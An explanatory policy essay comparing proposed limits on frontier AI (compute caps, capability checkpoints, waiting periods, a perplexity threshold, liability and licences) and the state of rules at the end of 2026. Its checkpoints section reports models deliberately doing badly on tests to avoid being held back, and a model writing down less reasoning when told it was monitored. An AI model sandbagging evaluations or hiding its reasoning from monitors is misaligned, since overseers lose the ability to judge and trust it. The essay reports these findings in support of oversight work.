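If the Netherlands used its chipmaking machines to demand limits on AI, its negotiators would have to define those limits. Inspectors have no instrument that measures generality or autonomy, so a ban on high levels of both couldn't be checked directly. Most proposals therefore limit something easier to observe, such as the computation that goes into a model or the time between one model and the next. But a developer may be able to stay within such a limit and still build what it was meant to prevent.

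### Compute caps and treaty exemptions

A compute cap limits how many calculations a developer may use to train or run a model. In a 2025 essay, Aguirre proposed a legal cap of 10²⁷ calculations for training and 10²⁰ calculations a second for running. The running limit is roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at full speed. Developers would have to account for the computation they use, and inspectors could check those accounts against chip sales, since only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. Aguirre also wants chips to have security features, like those in phones, that would help enforce the cap.

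A cap on training computation avoids the need to define a narrow system, because most narrow systems are small enough to fall under it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012 under an earlier name, drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ by the usual outside estimate. AlphaFold took one hundred-thousandth of that, which is a five-thousandth of the treaty's limit.

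Some specialised models are much larger. ESM3, a protein model that Hayes and colleagues (2025) describe in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, took about 10²⁴ calculations to train, almost exactly the treaty's limit. The treaty would let its agency make exceptions for such models in fields it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Officials would then have to judge individual systems after all, and a narrow system for protein design can be dangerous.

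### How a fixed cap erodes

Training methods keep improving, so the same computation produces a better model each year. If efficiency rises by a factor of g a year, a fixed cap allows the equivalent of F times as much computation after

t = ln F / ln g

years. The last column below shows how low a cap of 10²⁷ would have to fall within three years to keep the same effect.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Ten times as much | A hundred times as much | Equivalent cap after three years |
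|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 7.8 years | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |

Researchers disagree about which row is right. Ho and colleagues estimate that the necessary computation halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8 times a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months gives yearly rates from 5.3 down to 1.8. Amodei guessed about 4 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) used benchmark scores and found rates that were higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them. If AI assistance doubled the pace of this research, 2.8 times a year would become about 8.

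Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) question what such averages mean in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier estimates implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but the important improvements they tested in small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If so, a cap would erode more slowly than the table suggests, because some improvements help only in runs that the cap forbids.

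Computation at run time weakens the cap further. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training and longer thinking improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. If progress is 3 times a year, that equals 2.1 years of progress. A regulator who chose a cap by looking at models without reasoning would lose those two years as soon as developers added reasoning. Better scaffolding weakens the cap even more.

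Aguirre's limit on running a model addresses this only partly. A model that uses a trillion weights for each token needs about 2 × 10¹² calculations per token. If 1,200 agents each wrote 100 tokens a second, they would need 2.4 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second, about a quarter of 1% of the limit. So a group the size of the one behind the Hugging Face attack could probably run far below the limit.

Regulators could keep lowering the training cap as training becomes more efficient. Senate bill S.2938 might allow this. According to Congress Docket's summary, the bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition for Congress to approve. However, a falling cap would eventually restrict the specialist systems it was supposed to leave alone. If a cap that starts at 10²⁷ has to fall by a factor of 3 each year,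 it will reach the amount used to train ESM3 in a little over six years. At a factor of 6, it will take under four. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research into more efficient training. That addresses the cause, but research is much harder for inspectors to track than chips.

### Capability checkpoints

Checkpoints let a developer use as much computation as it likes until a model shows a dangerous ability. The developer must then prove that it can control the model before making it stronger. 80,000 Hours compares this to a builder who has to show that a skyscraper is sound before adding more floors. A big advantage over a fixed cap is that the delay lasts only until the problem is solved.

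AI companies already have a version of this in their "if-then commitments", which require specific safeguards once a model has specific abilities. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepted that many were vague and came with little justification. He defended them as first attempts that companies could improve with use, because rigorous research on the risks could easily take decades. That defence was reasonable in 2024, but 80,000 Hours points out that two years later each company still chooses its own thresholds, grades its own models and can change the thresholds whenever it likes.

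An independent body could take over that job, but it would still need tests it could trust. Researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly on tests when a good score would prevent their release. Reading a model's reasoning used to provide a second check, but GPT-6 Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. A checkpoint works much better for detecting an ability a model openly demonstrates, like finding an unknown flaw in a web browser, than for showing that a model has no harmful intentions.

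Checkpoints may also come too late, because a model that fails one already exists and can be stolen. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei wants companies to assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, and wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. An earlier assessment helps prevent theft, but assessors have to predict what the model will be able to do.

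### Waiting periods

A pace limit restricts how quickly AI can improve, whether or not anyone has found a danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under Anthropic's own rule, a newly trained model that advances the frontier can't work on future models for 14 days, except on safety. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

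The comparison is fairly good, because the wait matters most when AI research is fastest. Suppose each new model has to help build the next one. If building takes T days and the wait is W days, there can be at most 365 / (T + W) generations a year.

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

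Anthropic's 14-day wait makes little difference while models take months to build. A 90-day wait would limit even a highly automated laboratory to about four generations a year, but each could be a very large step because the rule doesn't limit how much a generation improves. The laboratory can also keep using the previous model for research during the wait. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

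Someone also has to check which model did what. An evaluator inside the company could do this by reading its research agents' records. The exemption for safety work would still be hard to police, because some research, such as a better way to train models to follow instructions, makes models both safer and more useful.

### OpenAI's perplexity measure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different pace limit on 22 November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests measuring pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. This measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next, so a lower value means better prediction.

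GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the models at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will pass until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to reading a model's reasoning.

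One important advantage of this limit over a compute cap is that it doesn't erode when someone finds a more efficient training method, because the score improves and the developer reaches the limit sooner. But it covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they were almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI's models learned to reason at length. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress.

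Scores are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test data. Pachocki acknowledges this problem and the gap in coverage. He adds that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that as models approach it, smaller improvements will mean larger jumps in ability. The proposal also does not specify the exact milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

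### Liability and licences

Liability lets developers build a system but makes them pay for the harm it causes. Aguirre wants strict liability, which applies even if the developer was careful, for systems with all three of his properties. The safe harbour for other systems would give developers a financial reason to build tools. Amodei prefers to keep liability based on fault. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect them from lawsuits.

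Courts check only after harm has occurred, and they can handle a bad insurance decision much better than a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, so even strict liability makes it bear only a tenth of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance could help with moderately large disasters, but no insurer could cover the worst ones.

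Licences control what people use a system for. A health regulator could license a program to read breast scans after testing it on that task, and punish anyone who sold it for other diagnoses. Licensing works well for specialised systems because the regulator knows what to test, but it does much less to limit general models. A developer could get twenty licences for twenty products that all run on the same model. A laboratory that used the model only for its own research might not need a licence, because it would sell nothing.

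### A coding specialist that can do AI research

A system's generality is hard to judge because it depends on how one divides up human work. Suppose a regulator lists ten kinds of office work and calls a system general if it matches skilled people in more than five. A program that only writes software matches them in one. But if the regulator divides software into six kinds, the same program counts as general. It may also do accounting and statistics quite well by writing programs for them, even though nobody trained it to.

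Legal definitions can be just as sensitive. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, including systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a version that covers only AI that "exceeds" humans across most domains. A system that equalled skilled people at everything would be illegal under the first wording and probably legal under the second, unless it could also overpower humanity. The intermediate strategy needs the first wording because such a system would be AGI.

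Neither version covers narrow systems, which is a problem if a narrow system can build a general one. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an existing general model on software and removes most of its knowledge of other subjects. The resulting model can no longer discuss medicine or law, but it can spend days designing and testing new AI models on its own.

| Limit | Would it stop this system? |
|---|---|
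| Compute cap | No, unless the general model it came from was over the cap |
| Capability checkpoint | Yes, if evaluators test for AI research and the model doesn't hide its ability |
| Waiting period | Only for a few weeks, and only if it counts as advancing the frontier |
| Perplexity limit | Perhaps if the test uses code, probably not if it uses general text |
| Strict liability for all three properties | No, because low generality earns a safe harbour |
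| Licences for named uses | Only if AI research needs its own licence |

The best approach is probably to specifically restrict AI systems from doing AI research, regardless of their other abilities. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024), a plan for preventing superintelligence, would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems, and Casar says his bill targets recursive self-improvement. But such a rule would also have borderline cases. A faster way to multiply large tables of numbers is useful for both forecasting weather and training language models, so a coding assistant that finds one helps AI research even if nobody asked it to.

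### Rules and promises at the end of 2026

Few of these limits are legally binding. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both apply to frontier developers and use training compute to determine who has to comply. Their thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ calculations, respectively, but neither law prohibits going above them.

| Measure | What it asks for | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
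| EU AI Act | Risk evaluation, security and incident reports for the most capable general models, plus duties for listed high-risk uses | Fines |
| SB 53 | A published safety framework and incident reports from large developers | Fines |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls, an oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None in law |
| Executive order, June | Sharing models with the government before release, if developers choose to | None |
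| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No capability research by new frontier models for 14 days | Lost credibility |
| OpenAI's perplexity limit | A common stopping point, still to be agreed | None |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | No superintelligence, and a pause until a new federal department sets rules | Up to 20 years in prison, if it became law |

The promises have still changed what companies do. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed giving outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. He also called for democratic countries to coordinate their companies and then try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access to new Claude models since mid-October. Outlook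 India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could make it possible to check several of the other limits, but Mowshowitz says the companies haven't given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei says he doesn't want a halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic tells investors that his call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic did delay its next large training run, but the delay was voluntary and the company can reverse it at any time. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI also points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

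The White House accord is similarly loose. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or standard test, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. An accompanying executive order directs the government to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. If that definition covers ordinary AI, a ban on superintelligence will be harder to explain.

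The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue in September. Such a channel could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis and might later carry information about treaty compliance. As announced, though, it doesn't limit what either country can build.

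Some current employees of AI companies want to go much further and signed a statement supporting the Sanders and Casar bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The bill had poor prospects in a Republican Congress. A Democratic majority takes over after the November elections, but President Trump can veto whatever it passes.

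### Objections to enforcement

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei's plan depends on a trustworthy regulator, which nobody has created. A government that wanted control of the technology would be tempted to take over an agency that could stop any frontier model. He also expects large companies to write rules that only they can afford to follow. High thresholds reduce this second danger, since a start-up with a small model would have nothing to report. But as a cap falls over time, inspectors have to check smaller firms and eventually private computers, which increases the risk to liberty.

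Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry about a regulator that is too weak. They argue that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval would let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to checkpoints as they stand now but a weaker one to a compute cap, because an inspector can count the chips that trained a model without understanding the model.

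Limits may also stall useful work. In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure. How much useful work a limit blocks depends a lot on the type of limit. A 90-day wait before a model can do AI research wouldn't affect a hospital that already uses the previous model, but a low compute cap could prevent the next model like ESM3.

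Noahpinion argues that slowing progress by half would only delay an intelligence explosion from perhaps 2028 to 2030, and that a complete halt isn't credible. The objection about delay holds for a limit on speed alone, but not for one that stays in place until researchers reach a milestone, as Pachocki proposes, although companies would have to keep to that limit for however long the research took. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them.

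Finally, limits could push development out of sight. Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new abilities from the public. That would be the worst kind of slowdown, since the strongest systems would still exist and fewer outsiders could study them. A limit on release alone would encourage this, so the rules have to cover training and internal use as well. Some developers may also move to countries without limits. Moving is harder while they need huge data centres and advanced chips, but it will get easier as training becomes more efficient.
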